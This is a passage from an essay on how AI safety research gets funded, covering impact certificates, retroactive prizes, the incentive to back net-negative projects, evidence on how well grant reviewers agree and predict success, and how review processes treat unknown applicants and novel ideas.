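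But investors had little to gain personally. In 2023 Manifund had avoided the rules on selling securities by admitting only accredited investors, who in practice had to earn more than about $200,000 a year. In 2024 anyone could invest, but they could use the proceeds only for charity. Few people took part. Halfway through, Manifund gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest. The money came from Anton Makiievskyi, who later funded the grantmaking.ai round. With an extra $5,000 for one thoughtful volunteer, these budgets came to $17,000, up to a third of what the market raised. The volunteers wrote useful comments, but they weren't risking their own money.

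Thin markets also make each investor's decision harder. The small investor quoted above was one of these volunteers and offered $100 to each of four projects. A week before the deadline, one project was still $14,740 short of its minimum and another was $7,752 short, so an offer to either was likely to achieve nothing unless much richer people also invested.

Money from later funders was even less certain than money from investors. Manifund named five possible buyers: the next ACX Grants, SFF, the LTFF and two other funds. None promised a sum. Alexander said he wouldn't buy certificates he valued at less than half their starting price, and warned that his partners might run short of money or prefer new applicants. The LTFF cut back sharply in 2025, the year it was supposed to consider buying certificates, and has since closed.

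There seems to be no public record of what any of the five paid. Manifold's *Which of the following ACX Grants Impact Certificates will be bought back*, a question that would close once the funds had announced their decisions, was still open in September 2025, with nearly every project at 50%. If the funds did pay, they did so too quietly to encourage anyone else to invest, and the market depends on investors trusting later funders to pay.

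By spring 2024, Manifund had said it hadn't found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions. Chen still thinks impact markets are the best way known to coordinate large-scale philanthropy. But in *What happened to impact markets* (2026), he writes that small trials "didn't pan out" because the complication isn't worth it for small sums. He had proposed a session on the subject at a conference that year, with Christiano and Alexander among the speakers, and nobody signed up.

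Chen now suggests that founders start companies. Early donors would buy ordinary shares, and a large funder could later award the company a prize or invest at a higher valuation and buy out the early donors. Company law already defines who owns what, so this would remove much of the confusion that put people off in 2024. But it wouldn't supply the missing buyers, and much good safety work happens inside nonprofits.

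### Paying afterwards without investors

Retroactive funding has had a far larger test without certificates. Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, uses its own tokens to reward software and other work that has already helped the network. In its third round, which ended in January 2024, more than 100 selected voters divided 30 million tokens, then worth roughly $100 million, among about 500 projects. The round shows that a funder can pay for past work on a large scale, but it provides little evidence on whether investors would find unknown people, because the projects had to support themselves in the meantime. Software also leaves records of who uses it, which makes its value easier to judge than that of most safety research.

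A small current example in AI safety is the Corrigibility Research Fund, which Max Harms manages as a volunteer. It supports research on AI systems that let people stay in control and correct them. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promised at least $200,000 for the year, about half as grants and half as prizes for finished work. Researchers don't apply for the prizes. Harms looks for good work in the places where they publish and welcomes suggestions by email. The same work can win more than once, including in later years if the fund survives.

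Harms paid the first $27,000 to six researchers in July. According to Manifund, he announced another $48,000 on 30 September and hopes to award more than $60,000 in December. In a comment under *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, he said he had set aside one prize for a critic of corrigibility. A critic might not have thought to apply to a fund with that name, so this is one way prizes can reach people who would not have applied.

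The fund's grants took more work. *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* reports that Harms read more than 100 applications, which asked for about $2.5 million in all, and gave $132,000 to eight people. Prizes spared him from reading applications and the winners from writing them. But the first six prizes averaged $4,500 each, and nobody can plan a year of research around a prize they may not win. People who need savings or a salary to pay next month's rent, and have neither, can't work first and hope for money later.

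Harms therefore wants grants to get work started and prizes to support it more fully once it has proved good. He would also love investors to pay researchers for a share of future prizes. That would solve the founder's cash problem if investors took part, but few did in 2024.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has gone further in committing money in advance. It has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting a particular kind of safety inspection between leading AI companies, and Jaan Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million. An investor could plan around this promise much more easily than around five funds that might be interested. The prize is far too large and specific to help most newcomers, but SFF could make the same kind of promise for smaller pieces of work.

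### Harmful projects that investors would still fund

If later funders did commit serious money, the incentive to back risky projects would become a more important problem. Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022) point out in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* that investors profit when a risky project turns out well but pay nothing extra when it does harm.

Suppose a project costs $10,000 and has an even chance of doing $100,000 of good or $200,000 of harm. On average it does $50,000 of harm, so no sensible funder would give it a grant. If it goes well, though, a later funder might pay $100,000 for the shares. If it goes badly, the shares are worth nothing, just as if the project had failed without doing harm. An investor who puts in $10,000 therefore expects to get back $50,000, and would expect the same if the possible harm were $200 million.

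A regrantor who funds a harmful project has usually misjudged it, but investors in impact certificates can all know that a project is harmful on average and still want to buy its certificates. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt worry most about work on catastrophic risks, where an outreach campaign can backfire, an experiment can go wrong, or research can intensify the race between AI companies.

The Impact Markets team replied that prize contests have the same flaw and don't routinely cause catastrophes, and that anyone with money and a following can already reward whatever they like. That answer is fair for a small contest with a narrow subject, but weaker for a market meant to fund any project a large crowd of investors can think of.

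Denis Drescher, a member of that team, proposed that later funders pay no more than a project was worth in expectation before it started. The example project was worth minus $50,000, so they would pay nothing even if it succeeded. This works if every funder follows the rule, but a single funder who doesn't can make the project profitable for investors. Investors still expect a profit if they see more than a 20% chance that a careless funder will pay the full $100,000 for a success, because at 20% the expected payment is 0.5 × 0.2 × $100,000, or $10,000. Even careful funders may look at a success and forget how dangerous the project seemed beforehand. The rule also requires some of the prediction that retroactive funding was meant to avoid, though Alexander thinks spotting possible harm is easier than predicting success.

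Another suggestion is to require a deposit that investors lose if the project does harm. In the example, the deposit would have to exceed $80,000, eight times the project's cost, to make the investment unprofitable. Few people could lock up that much for an unknown founder, and no deposit would cover a catastrophe. Insurance would tie up less money. An insurer who had to pay for the harm would charge at least $100,000 for this project, twice what the investor expects to receive, but very little for a safe one. Founders would have to buy the insurance at the start, and the insurer would need enough money to pay for the harm.

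Deposits and insurance also require somebody to recognise the harm afterwards. People who work on AI safety still disagree about whether founding OpenAI did more good than harm, so it's hard to imagine an insurer settling a claim over it.

Letting sceptics bet against a project doesn't help. A commenter on Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's post imagined a harmful project with a 10% chance of turning out well, in which case its shares would be worth $1 million, and otherwise nothing. The correct price for the shares would be $100,000, so anyone who bet on a lower price would lose money on average, even though they were right that the project was harmful.

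The most practical remedy is for the marketplace's staff to refuse dangerous projects. The Impact Markets team could hide or delete certificates, and was ready to cap their value and limit resale. These measures may be enough on a site where the staff can read every proposal and the few likely buyers are cautious. Screening projects requires the same expertise that Manifund's staff need to veto a harmful regrant, and it becomes harder as the market grows. In a comment under *Being an individual alignment grantmaker*, Drescher listed five remedies that he wanted to combine if possible, but he wasn't confident that they were sufficient.

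The people who build a marketplace have the same skewed incentive as its investors. If they expect to sell certificates for having built it, they gain when it does well and lose nothing comparable when it does harm. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt therefore asked funders to support work on impact markets only with ordinary grants, paid in advance.

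## How well reviewers predict which proposals will succeed

Staff reviewers, regrantors and investors in impact certificates have to guess which projects will go well. AI safety funders have published little about how often they guess right. Government science agencies have decades of review scores, which researchers have used to measure how much reviewers agree and how well the scores predict results.

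The usual measure of agreement is inter-rater reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals rather than from differences between reviewers or from chance. It ranges from 0, where one reviewer's score doesn't help predict another's, to 1, where all reviewers give the same proposal the same score. If a single review has reliability r, the average of n independent reviews has reliability nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), because the reviewers' quirks partly cancel out. With r = 0.25, averaging three reviews gives a reliability of 0.5, and averaging nine gives 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability.

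Predictive validity is how well scores forecast what a project later achieves. Reviewers who agree can still be wrong, for instance if they all favour famous universities. But scores that are mostly noise can't predict much.

### How far reviewers agree

Cole, Cole and Simon (1981) took 150 proposals in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, half of which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had recently funded and the rest of which it had rejected. They sent each proposal to an average of about four new reviewers, whose ratings would have reversed the NSF's decision in a quarter of cases. Coin tosses would have reversed half, so Cole and his colleagues concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on its merits and its author, and half on which reviewers it happened to get.

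Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, thought this was hyperbole. The two sets of average ratings correlated at 0.60 to 0.66, which he considered respectable, and he saw the "reversals" as only a more dramatic way of stating those correlations. His arithmetic was right. If scores follow a bell curve, correlations of that size put 27% to 30% of proposals in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. They also imply a reliability of about 0.3 for a single reviewer, close to what later studies found.

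Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) studied 2,705 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. A panel of seven to 13 members scored each one, according to Lab Online's *Winning research funding roulette can come down to chance*, and the council used the average. Graves and his colleagues estimated how the results would have varied with random differences in the members' scores. They found that 61% of proposals would never have won funding, 9% would always have won it, and 29% would have won it sometimes. Most of the rejected proposals would have been rejected every time, but 59% of the 620 funded proposals would sometimes have missed out.

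Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. Their paper, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, found no agreement about quality in either the reviewers' scores or their written critiques. The reviewers also disagreed about how many strengths and weaknesses should correspond to a given score.

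But all 25 applications had won funding. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) explains why this matters. Reliability compares how much proposals differ from each other with how much reviewers disagree about each one, so it falls when a study includes only similar proposals, even if the reviewers are just as careful. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications of all quality levels, the estimated reliability was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. Among roughly the best-scored two-thirds, the estimate was exactly zero.

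NIH reviewers don't score at random, but their scores are not much help to a funder who can pay for only 6% of applications. That funder has to choose among the good ones, and reviewers agree least about those. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for more than 80% of the weaker applications, but only about a third of the top-scoring ones.

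The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), found similar numbers in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, and the average of the three to five reviews that each application typically received had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. The funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75. If the grantmaking.ai round had needed a similar number, say nine for each of the 438 applications that passed its screen, it would have required nearly 4,000 reviews. At fifteen minutes each, that is about 1,000 hours of work to give away $1 million.

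Training reviewers, for example by having them practise on the same few applications, probably wouldn't help much either, though clearer criteria may do more. Hesselberg and colleagues traced only about 3% of the variation in disagreement to reviewers' stable habits, such as being harsh or lenient, and calculated that correcting for these would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%. Most of the variation came from how particular reviewers responded to particular applications. Specialists disagreed with one another more than general panel members did, perhaps because they noticed more to argue about. Reviewers who had to study an application in depth disagreed slightly less.

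Some funders report much better agreement. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework*, found that experts' independent scores for European research fellowships and training grants were usually close together. But close scores can be uninformative. Of the four Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest gaps between reviewers' scores and the lowest reliability, because its reviewers gave nearly everything a similar score.

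Discussion doesn't solve the problem of disagreement among reviewers. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) shows that discussion brought members of the same panel closer to agreement but didn't bring different panels closer to each other.

### Whether better scores go with better research

The best evidence that reviewers can predict anything comes from a 2015 study by the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha of more than 130,000 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. Each grant had a percentile score, with 0 the best. Li and Agha counted the papers, citations and patents that followed, and compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year. They also controlled for the applicant's earlier papers, grants, degrees and university, to test whether reviewers learned anything from the proposal that they couldn't have learned from a CV.

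Reviewers' scores apparently did predict which grants would succeed. An economist quoted in Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* concluded that reviewers "do on average have a clue". Grants with scores about ten points worse had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents. Scores were best at identifying rare successes, and were not useful for predicting which grants would produce papers that hardly anyone cited.

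In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016), Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalyzed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because by then the NIH seldom funded anything worse. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, using the scores to pick the more-cited grant would have worked 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations. Fang and his colleagues suggested that reviewers could just as well identify the top fifth of proposals and choose among them by lottery.

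These findings are compatible. Even in Fang's group, each percentile point corresponded to about 9.6 citations, so grants at the 5th percentile averaged about 96 more citations than grants at the 15th. But individual grants varied far more, with a standard deviation of about 600 citations. An agency making a thousand grants would therefore gain roughly 96,000 citations by choosing the better-scored group, while someone choosing between two proposals would learn almost nothing from a ten-point difference. Most funders of early-stage safety work are closer to the second situation.

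Restricted range matters here too. Suppose scores correlated at 0.3 with results across all applicants, explaining 9% of the variation. Among the top-scoring fifth, they would explain only about 2%, because reviewers would already have used most of their knowledge to reject everyone else. Fang's 1% is therefore compatible with reviewers being moderately good at telling strong applicants from weak ones.

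Citations are also a crude measure because they depend on the size of the field and the year of the grant, and Fang and colleagues couldn't adjust for the year. Some of the variation that scores didn't explain has nothing to do with the quality of the work, and no reviewer could have predicted it.

The evidence suggests that reviewers have only a modest ability to predict which proposals will succeed. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding's literature review, which Hesselberg and colleagues quote, called peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". Li and Agha found that the roughly 1% of grants with scores worse than 50, which NIH officials had funded as exceptions, did better than their scores suggested. This gives some support to letting one person overrule a panel, though the officials made such exceptions very rarely and presumably only when they had a strong reason.

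### The missing outcomes of rejected proposals

Neither team could say what the rejected proposals would have achieved. A funder that turns down brilliant outsiders and funds competent insiders would have an excellent record if people looked only at its grants. Rejected proposals are hard to study because US agencies have resisted releasing information about them, as Erosheva and colleagues note. Even with that information, a researcher would struggle to tell whether a rejected project achieved little because the proposal was weak or because it lacked funding.

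An economic stimulus gave the NIH extra money, which it used to fund proposals that had scored too low for the normal budget. Park, Lee and Kim (2015), as described in Clancy's *What does peer review know?*, found that the normally funded proposals produced 13% more publications than the stimulus-funded ones. The most-cited paper from a stimulus grant had 7% fewer citations than the most-cited paper from a normal grant. So reviewers had ranked the two groups correctly, but the stimulus-funded projects did almost as well. This is only a partial test of reviewers' predictions, because these projects were presumably the best of the rejected proposals and nobody ran the same test on the rest.

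Public applications make this kind of research much easier. The grantmaking.ai round left 548 applications unfunded, including at least 58 that a reviewer had endorsed. In two years, anyone could look up what those 58 applicants did and compare them with the 33 who received grants. The most useful cases would be people who found money elsewhere, since they'd have had a similar chance to do the work. A private fund could follow up its own rejections just as well without publishing names, but outsiders would have to trust its account.

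### What became of ACX Grants

Most stories about successful safety grants, including those about MATS, Theorem and Timaeus, come from funders who chose them after the projects had succeeded. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* is more useful because it covers all 73 numbered projects from the first two rounds, which cost about $3 million. Scott Alexander asked the grantees what had happened and mostly printed their own words.

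The list includes many disappointments. One researcher found his project harder than expected and returned the money. A biologist trying to influence which flu strains go into vaccines decided it wasn't feasible. Many grantees hadn't replied, and Alexander found no sign of work on two of their projects. But grantees who don't reply may still have done the work. Alexander had lost track of one group for years before its update told him it had tried to replicate eleven psychology papers.

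Among the AI safety results, one grant helped an anonymous applicant interview for a professorship, and that person now leads AI safety research at a university. A lobbying grant in Australia led to Good Ancestors, which Alexander credits with getting the government to sign an international declaration on AI safety, work with organisations concerned with existential risk, and possibly extend charity tax deductions to some effective altruist causes. He thinks these results together repay a substantial part of the cost of both rounds. Another team proposed software for checking drug trial designs but switched to AI safety when GPT-4 came out, and two of its members went on to work at Anthropic. Reviewers could not have predicted that outcome from the application, though they might have noticed that the applicants were capable.

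Self-reports like these are fairly reliable on whether a project finished, and very reliable when someone admits that it didn't. They are weak evidence of how much good the project did or whether it needed the grant. Alexander suspected that his lobbying grantees looked best partly because lobbyists are good at sounding successful. He admired a published survey on medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers, but couldn't tell whether it had changed anyone's mind.

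Alexander tried to estimate the value of the whole programme. Startups from the two rounds were worth about $50 million, and an early investor might have owned 5% of them, or $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants had gone to startups, so if the charities did equally well, they were "worth" another $10 million. The total of $12.5 million is well above the programme's $3 million cost, but $10 million of it depends on the assumption about charities, and much of the startups' value came from one company. Alexander treated the figure only as a sanity check.

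Alexander found that people with obvious credentials usually did better than small, scrappy teams, which disappointed him, and that well-written applications tended to come from people who delivered. When he had thought an idea was cool but couldn't see how it would pay off, his doubts proved right "in almost every case". That would make him a much better forecaster than the NIH's committees, but he was recalling his doubts after learning the results, and only about projects he had funded. If he had written down a probability of success for each applicant, he could have checked his memory. A fund manager at the LTFF had doubts about Manifold, which became one of ACX Grants' standout successes.

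Astral Codex Ten's 2025 round was a chance to test how consistently reviewers score applications and how well they predict success. It made 42 grants, and the 39 it described averaged about $42,000. About 100 people who had offered to help with evaluation weren't needed because no grant clearly matched their expertise. Some of them could have scored a random sample of applications without seeing anyone else's opinion. Their scores would have provided an estimate of reliability for this kind of funding and forecasts to check later, including forecasts about rejected applicants.

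Even then, one round would provide little evidence about which approach works better. If two funders each made 42 grants, and each grant had a 10% chance of a big success at one funder and a 5% chance at the other, the better funder would have no more successes than the worse one about a quarter of the time. Comparing public review, closed review and regranting by their results will require hundreds of grants from each, or much larger differences in success rates.

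### Judging safety work without citations

Early-stage safety applicants are probably harder to judge than NIH applicants, who send detailed research plans and usually have published papers. But an open call attracts applications of more varied quality, which will raise measured reliability because reviewers can easily agree about the worst ones. This won't help reviewers choose between two promising applicants they don't know.

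Citations would be a bad way to judge which reviewers chose well. Much AI safety work, such as training people or advising a government, produces few papers. A paper may also be cited because it helps companies build more capable AI models, which some safety researchers would count as harm. And work that rules out a bad approach can be valuable even if few papers cite it.

A funder could instead ask experts to judge the finished work without telling them who paid for it or what the reviewers had predicted. This would be an improvement, but experts also disagree about results, as the judges did in Alexander's trial of impact certificates. Such disagreement hides whatever skill reviewers have at predicting success. The expected correlation between two measures can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the original scores and the later judgments each had a reliability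 of 0.5, their expected correlation would be at most 0.5, even if reviewers and experts were trying to measure the same thing.

For small grants, then, a funder should get most of the benefit of review from quickly screening out weak or harmful projects, and much less from carefully ranking the finalists. This counts against spending months on a $10,000 decision. It counts less against the work Jake Mendel did with Jason Gross to turn a small request into something far more ambitious, because the NIH studies measure how well reviewers choose among proposals as written and don't measure the value of improving one.

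## Which process finds promising unknown people

A funder can miss a promising unknown person in two ways. The funder may never hear of them, because it takes no applications or the person never thinks of applying. Or a reviewer may mark down their application because the reviewer doesn't recognize their name or the idea looks strange.

An open application form largely solves the problem of getting noticed, whether the applications are public or, like BlueDot's, private. Somebody has to seek out the people who don't apply, as Joel Becker sought out Robert Long.

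When reviewers mark down unknown applicants, the problem is harder to fix because it happens after the application arrives. On balance, the evidence, mostly from science funding and publishing, supports letting one person approve a grant, though less firmly than supporters of regranting might like.

### Unfamiliar names

Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, a young researcher with 42, submitted a joint paper to a finance journal. In an experiment reported in *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, showing some only Smith's name, some only Inoua's and some no name. *Pandora's Box* reports that 38.5% of those who saw Smith's name agreed to review, compared with 28.5% of those who saw Inoua's.

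People who agree to read a laureate's paper may differ from people who agree to read a stranger's, so the team took reviewers who had accepted without seeing a name and gave them one of the three versions at random. Of those who saw Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's.

Few applicants for safety grants compete with a Nobel laureate, so the more relevant comparison is between an unknown name and no name. Reviewers recommended rejection 65% of the time when they saw the unknown author's name and 48% of the time when they saw no name, which is an argument for letting newcomers apply anonymously. But the experiment used a single paper, and journal reviewers judge finished work. Grant reviewers have a better reason to care who the applicant is, because the applicant still has to do the project.

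*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 21,535 papers from 71 leading computer science conferences. Newcomers to a conference wrote a smaller share of its papers at conferences where reviewers could see authors' names, even after allowing for the conference's size, age and reputation. However, the conferences chose their own rules, so something else about them may explain the difference.

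### Unfamiliar ideas

Hiding applicants' names doesn't help when their ideas are unfamiliar. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) studied a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school asked for new hypotheses about endocrine disease and received 150 proposals of about six pages each. Each of 142 faculty members scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them or what the other evaluators thought.

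To measure novelty without relying on anyone's opinion, the team had a librarian tag each proposal with standard medical keywords, an average of about twelve per proposal. Twelve keywords make 66 pairs, and the team calculated what fraction of a proposal's pairs had never appeared together in the published medical literature. The team also compared each proposal's keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers, to see how close the proposal was to the evaluator's field.

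Very novel proposals got lower scores. A straight-line fit that adjusts for topic, the applicant's publications and features of the proposal puts the most novel proposal about 2.7 points below the least novel. However, a little novelty raised scores, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals.

Boudreau and colleagues could assign evaluators at random but not novelty, so they couldn't rule out that very novel ideas are worse on average. *Is novel research worth doing?* found that reviewers' recommendations at 49 journals were only weakly related to a paper's novelty, which suggests that reviewers don't mind novelty much. The results may differ because grant reviewers have to guess whether a strange idea will work, while journal reviewers can see whether it did. If so, the penalty for novelty will be heaviest in early-stage funding, where reviewers have the least evidence.

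The finding about closeness is more reliable because evaluators were assigned to proposals at random. Evaluators scored the proposals nearest their own work about a point lower than those furthest from it, probably because experts notice more flaws. When the team ranked proposals by the scores of their closest evaluators instead of everyone's average, each proposal moved by about 32 places out of 150.

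This is a problem for any funder that compares projects across fields. An interpretability researcher on a mixed panel may be too hard on interpretability proposals and too easily impressed by policy ones. A regrantor who funds only one field avoids the problem, because they judge every candidate equally harshly and the budget still goes to the best of them. A regrantor who also funds work outside their field may be too generous there. These are reasons to choose regrantors with narrow expertise and ask them to stay within it, though covering every field would take many of them.

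### How one rejection affects the next application

A newcomer who narrowly misses a first grant may never become known. The Dutch research council ranks recent PhDs who apply for its €250,000 early-career grants and funds those above a strict cut-off. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it, whose review scores were almost identical.

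Over the next eight years, excluding the first grant, the narrow winners received more than twice as much as the narrow losers from four later grant programmes, a difference of about €180,000. The winners were also more likely to become full professors (28% against 19%). But they did not outperform the losers in publications or citations, so better research doesn't seem to explain their later success. The first grant may have impressed later reviewers, or given the winners time to write better proposals. Sociologists use the term "Matthew effect" for this pattern, in which early success makes later success more likely even among people of equal ability.

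Part of the gap arose because the narrow losers applied less often. Of the narrow winners, 59% applied for the council's next grant and 26% won it. Only 40% of the narrow losers applied, and 10% won. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded one time in four, about 15% of them would have won, which would have closed nearly a third of the gap.

The effect may be smaller or shorter elsewhere. *Early-career setback and future career impact* reports that scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant received $290,000 less from the NIH than narrow winners over the next five years, but about the same amount in the five years after that. The Dutch programme is the main source of money for young scientists in the Netherlands, so being rejected by it probably does more damage than being rejected by one funder among several.

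Bol and colleagues suggest a nearly free remedy, telling rejected applicants how close they came to being funded. The grantmaking.ai round did something like this for applicants whom a reviewer endorsed but nobody funded, and a private fund could do it by email.

Public grants probably strengthen the Matthew effect, because every later funder can see who has already won one. This helps a person whom a regrantor discovers, as it helped Timaeus, but puts an equally good person whom nobody has picked further behind. Bol and colleagues ask whether funders should stop showing reviewers an applicant's earlier awards. A private fund could try this, but on Manifund reviewers could still easily look up the earlier awards.

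### When one person can overrule the scores

The energy agency ARPA-E collects outside reviews of every full proposal but doesn't have to follow them. A programme director reads the reviews and the applicants' replies, then recommends which projects to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) compares the directors' choices between 2009 and 2015 with the reviewers' scores.

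About half of the funded projects were chosen despite low scores. Directors were more likely to fund a proposal when its reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one of them loved it, and they seemed to like proposals that reviewers called "creative". On average, the low-scoring projects did as well as the others on short-term measures such as patents and publications.

The low-scoring projects did not do worse, so either the reviewers' scores were poor predictors of success or the directors knew something that made up for them. We can't tell from the study which is true, or what the rejected proposals would have achieved. The study began as consulting work for the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), which also concluded that the directors' freedom encouraged risk-taking. Kearney invests in some companies that ARPA-E has funded.

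For AI safety, the ARPA-E evidence supports individual discretion inside closed review at least as much as it supports regranting. ARPA-E's directors are technical experts on three-year appointments who design the whole programme and read several reviews of each proposal, while regranting takes only a few hours a month. A Coefficient grantmaker with specialist knowledge and a boss who rarely rejects their recommendations would be a closer match to these directors than a regrantor would.

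The study also does not show that directors favour unknown people. It measured how much reviewers disagreed and which words they used, but a creative proposal can come from a famous laboratory.

Unfamiliar ideas should do better with regrantors, even if regrantors dislike novelty as much as anyone else, because a project needs only one enthusiastic person with their own budget. Suppose 13 people independently score two equally good projects out of 10. The ordinary one averages 6, and the novel one averages 5 because reviewers are wary of it. Each project's scores have a standard deviation of 1.7, as in the medical school's competition after Boudreau and colleagues removed differences between proposals and between evaluators.

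| | Ordinary project's chance of funding | Novel project's chance of funding |
|---|---|---|
| A panel funds anything that averages 6 or more | 50% | 2% |
| Each person funds anything they score above 8.5 | 61% | 23% |

The 13 people are equally biased in both rows, but averaging the panel's ratings removes the chance variation that might have got the novel project funded. The calculation assumes that reviewers disagree equally about both projects, which is what Boudreau and colleagues found. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) argue in *Choose Your Moments* that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. If they are right, individual budgets would help the novel project even more, though they would also help a bad novel project.

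Grantmakers also have to use the freedom they are given. From 1990 to 2006, the US National Science Foundation let its staff make small, short grants without outside review. According to the Good Science Project, an evaluation found the programme highly successful at producing transformative results, yet staff spent only about 0.6% of the budget on it. ARPA-E's directors leave after a few years, so they have no long career at the agency to protect. Most regrantors have other jobs, which should free them in the same way, although SFF's payback rule gives its Speculators a reason to please the evaluators.

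### Funding people for longer

After a funder finds a newcomer with a risky idea, that person also needs time to fail. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi proposed three projects to the NIH. Reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent almost all his effort on the third. When he applied to renew the grant, the reviewers wrote that they were glad he hadn't followed their advice, and he later won a Nobel Prize for the work.

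*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) retells the story but doesn't rely on it. The paper compares researchers at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similar scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and had NIH funding. A typical NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a specified project. HHMI appoints researchers for five years, usually renews them at least once, and expects them to change direction when something isn't working. Those it doesn't renew get two more years of funding while they look for another source.

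HHMI's researchers published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than their own least-cited earlier work. Flops rose roughly in line with total output, so the increase in highly cited papers is better evidence that the researchers used their freedom well. HHMI might have chosen scientists who were about to do their best work, although the people who ran the study tried to allow for this.

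HHMI doesn't find unknown people, because universities nominate its candidates, who already run laboratories. Those it funds publish about 29 papers in their first five years of support. Regrantors can make the first grant to an unknown person, but their average grant of about $15,000 supports someone for only a few months. A funder with far more money then has to keep supporting the person through early failures. If that funder asks for results after three months, the newcomer will sensibly choose a project that can produce some in that time.

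### What crowds do differently

Crowdfunding uses no expert reviewers. In *Crowdfunding scientific research*, Sauermann, Franzoni and Shafi (2019) studied 725 campaigns on Experiment.com, where scientists ask the public for money and receive nothing unless they reach their target. Overall, 48% of campaigns succeeded. The success rate was 61% for students who had not yet started a doctorate and 33% for associate and full professors.

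The students asked for less money, which explains part of the difference. After Sauermann and colleagues adjusted for the funding target, the field and other features of the project, the students' odds of success were still nearly three times the professors'. Listing earlier publications made little difference to the odds. On this evidence, crowds hold being unknown against applicants much less than grant reviewers do, though professors who turn to crowdfunding may be bringing ideas that other funders have rejected.

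An undergraduate unknown to reviewers may still be well known to donors. Sauermann and colleagues cite earlier research in which scientists did better if they had built an audience before their crowdfunding campaign. They also cite studies of other crowdfunding sites where radical projects were less likely to get funded. Crowds may therefore be more willing than experts to fund people who are unknown to reviewers but have a following, without being more willing to fund unfamiliar ideas.

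The campaigns also asked for small sums, with a median target of $3,500. On average, they budgeted only 3% to pay the people running them, and most of the money was for equipment, materials and services. But someone leaving a job to try safety research mainly needs money to live on.

Experiment.com's success rate measures how often projects raised money, not whether the crowd chose well. In 2016, Ethan Mollick and Ramana Nanda compared the crowd's judgment with that of experts, whom they asked to judge theatre projects from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The two groups mostly agreed. When they disagreed, the crowd was usually the one willing to fund the project. Projects that only the crowd liked turned out about as well as those that both groups liked.

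That is encouraging for theatre, where the crowd is also the audience and knows what it would like to see, but donors can't judge a proposal on verifying AI training in the same way. Manifund's donors are also mostly not a general crowd, since many of the best-known ones are regrantors. Manifund therefore doesn't get the full benefit of a public that ignores reputations, though it also avoids some of the public's ignorance.

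### Who was new among safety grantees

Nobody seems to have published the share of a safety funder's grantees who had never received a safety grant before, which would be the simplest measure. The public records contain only partial evidence.

Some of the grants from the grantmaking.ai round look like they went to newcomers, such as the econometrician moving into AI. Others went to projects with a history. One of the $50,000 grants went to "Getting Split-Personality Training ready for deployment", according to the round's Manifund payment page. A project called "Split Personality Training" had received about $3,000 from the regrantors Marius Hobbhahn and Austin Chen in May 2025. If it is the same project, as the name suggests, the regrantors found it first and the public round then helped it grow, which is a good use of a public round.

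The regrantors' record is more detailed because they write down their reasons. In the latest cycle, eight projects received about $1.1 million of the roughly $2 million. Only one of the eight, Lyptus Research in Sydney, describes itself on Manifund as early-stage. It received $150,000, all from Becker. The others include Forethought, Lightcone, a film by experienced filmmakers, and a fellowship for bloggers that may have passed some money on to newcomers.

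The regrantors often already knew the people or their work. Neel Nanda wrote, "I asked Forethought to apply." He also gave $19,000 to a project called "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning", whose name suggests that the researchers were his own trainees. Chen had been a fan of the team behind AI Digest since an earlier product. *Why I funded PIBBSS* explains that the funder of this research fellowship respected its operations director a lot but didn't know its research director very well.

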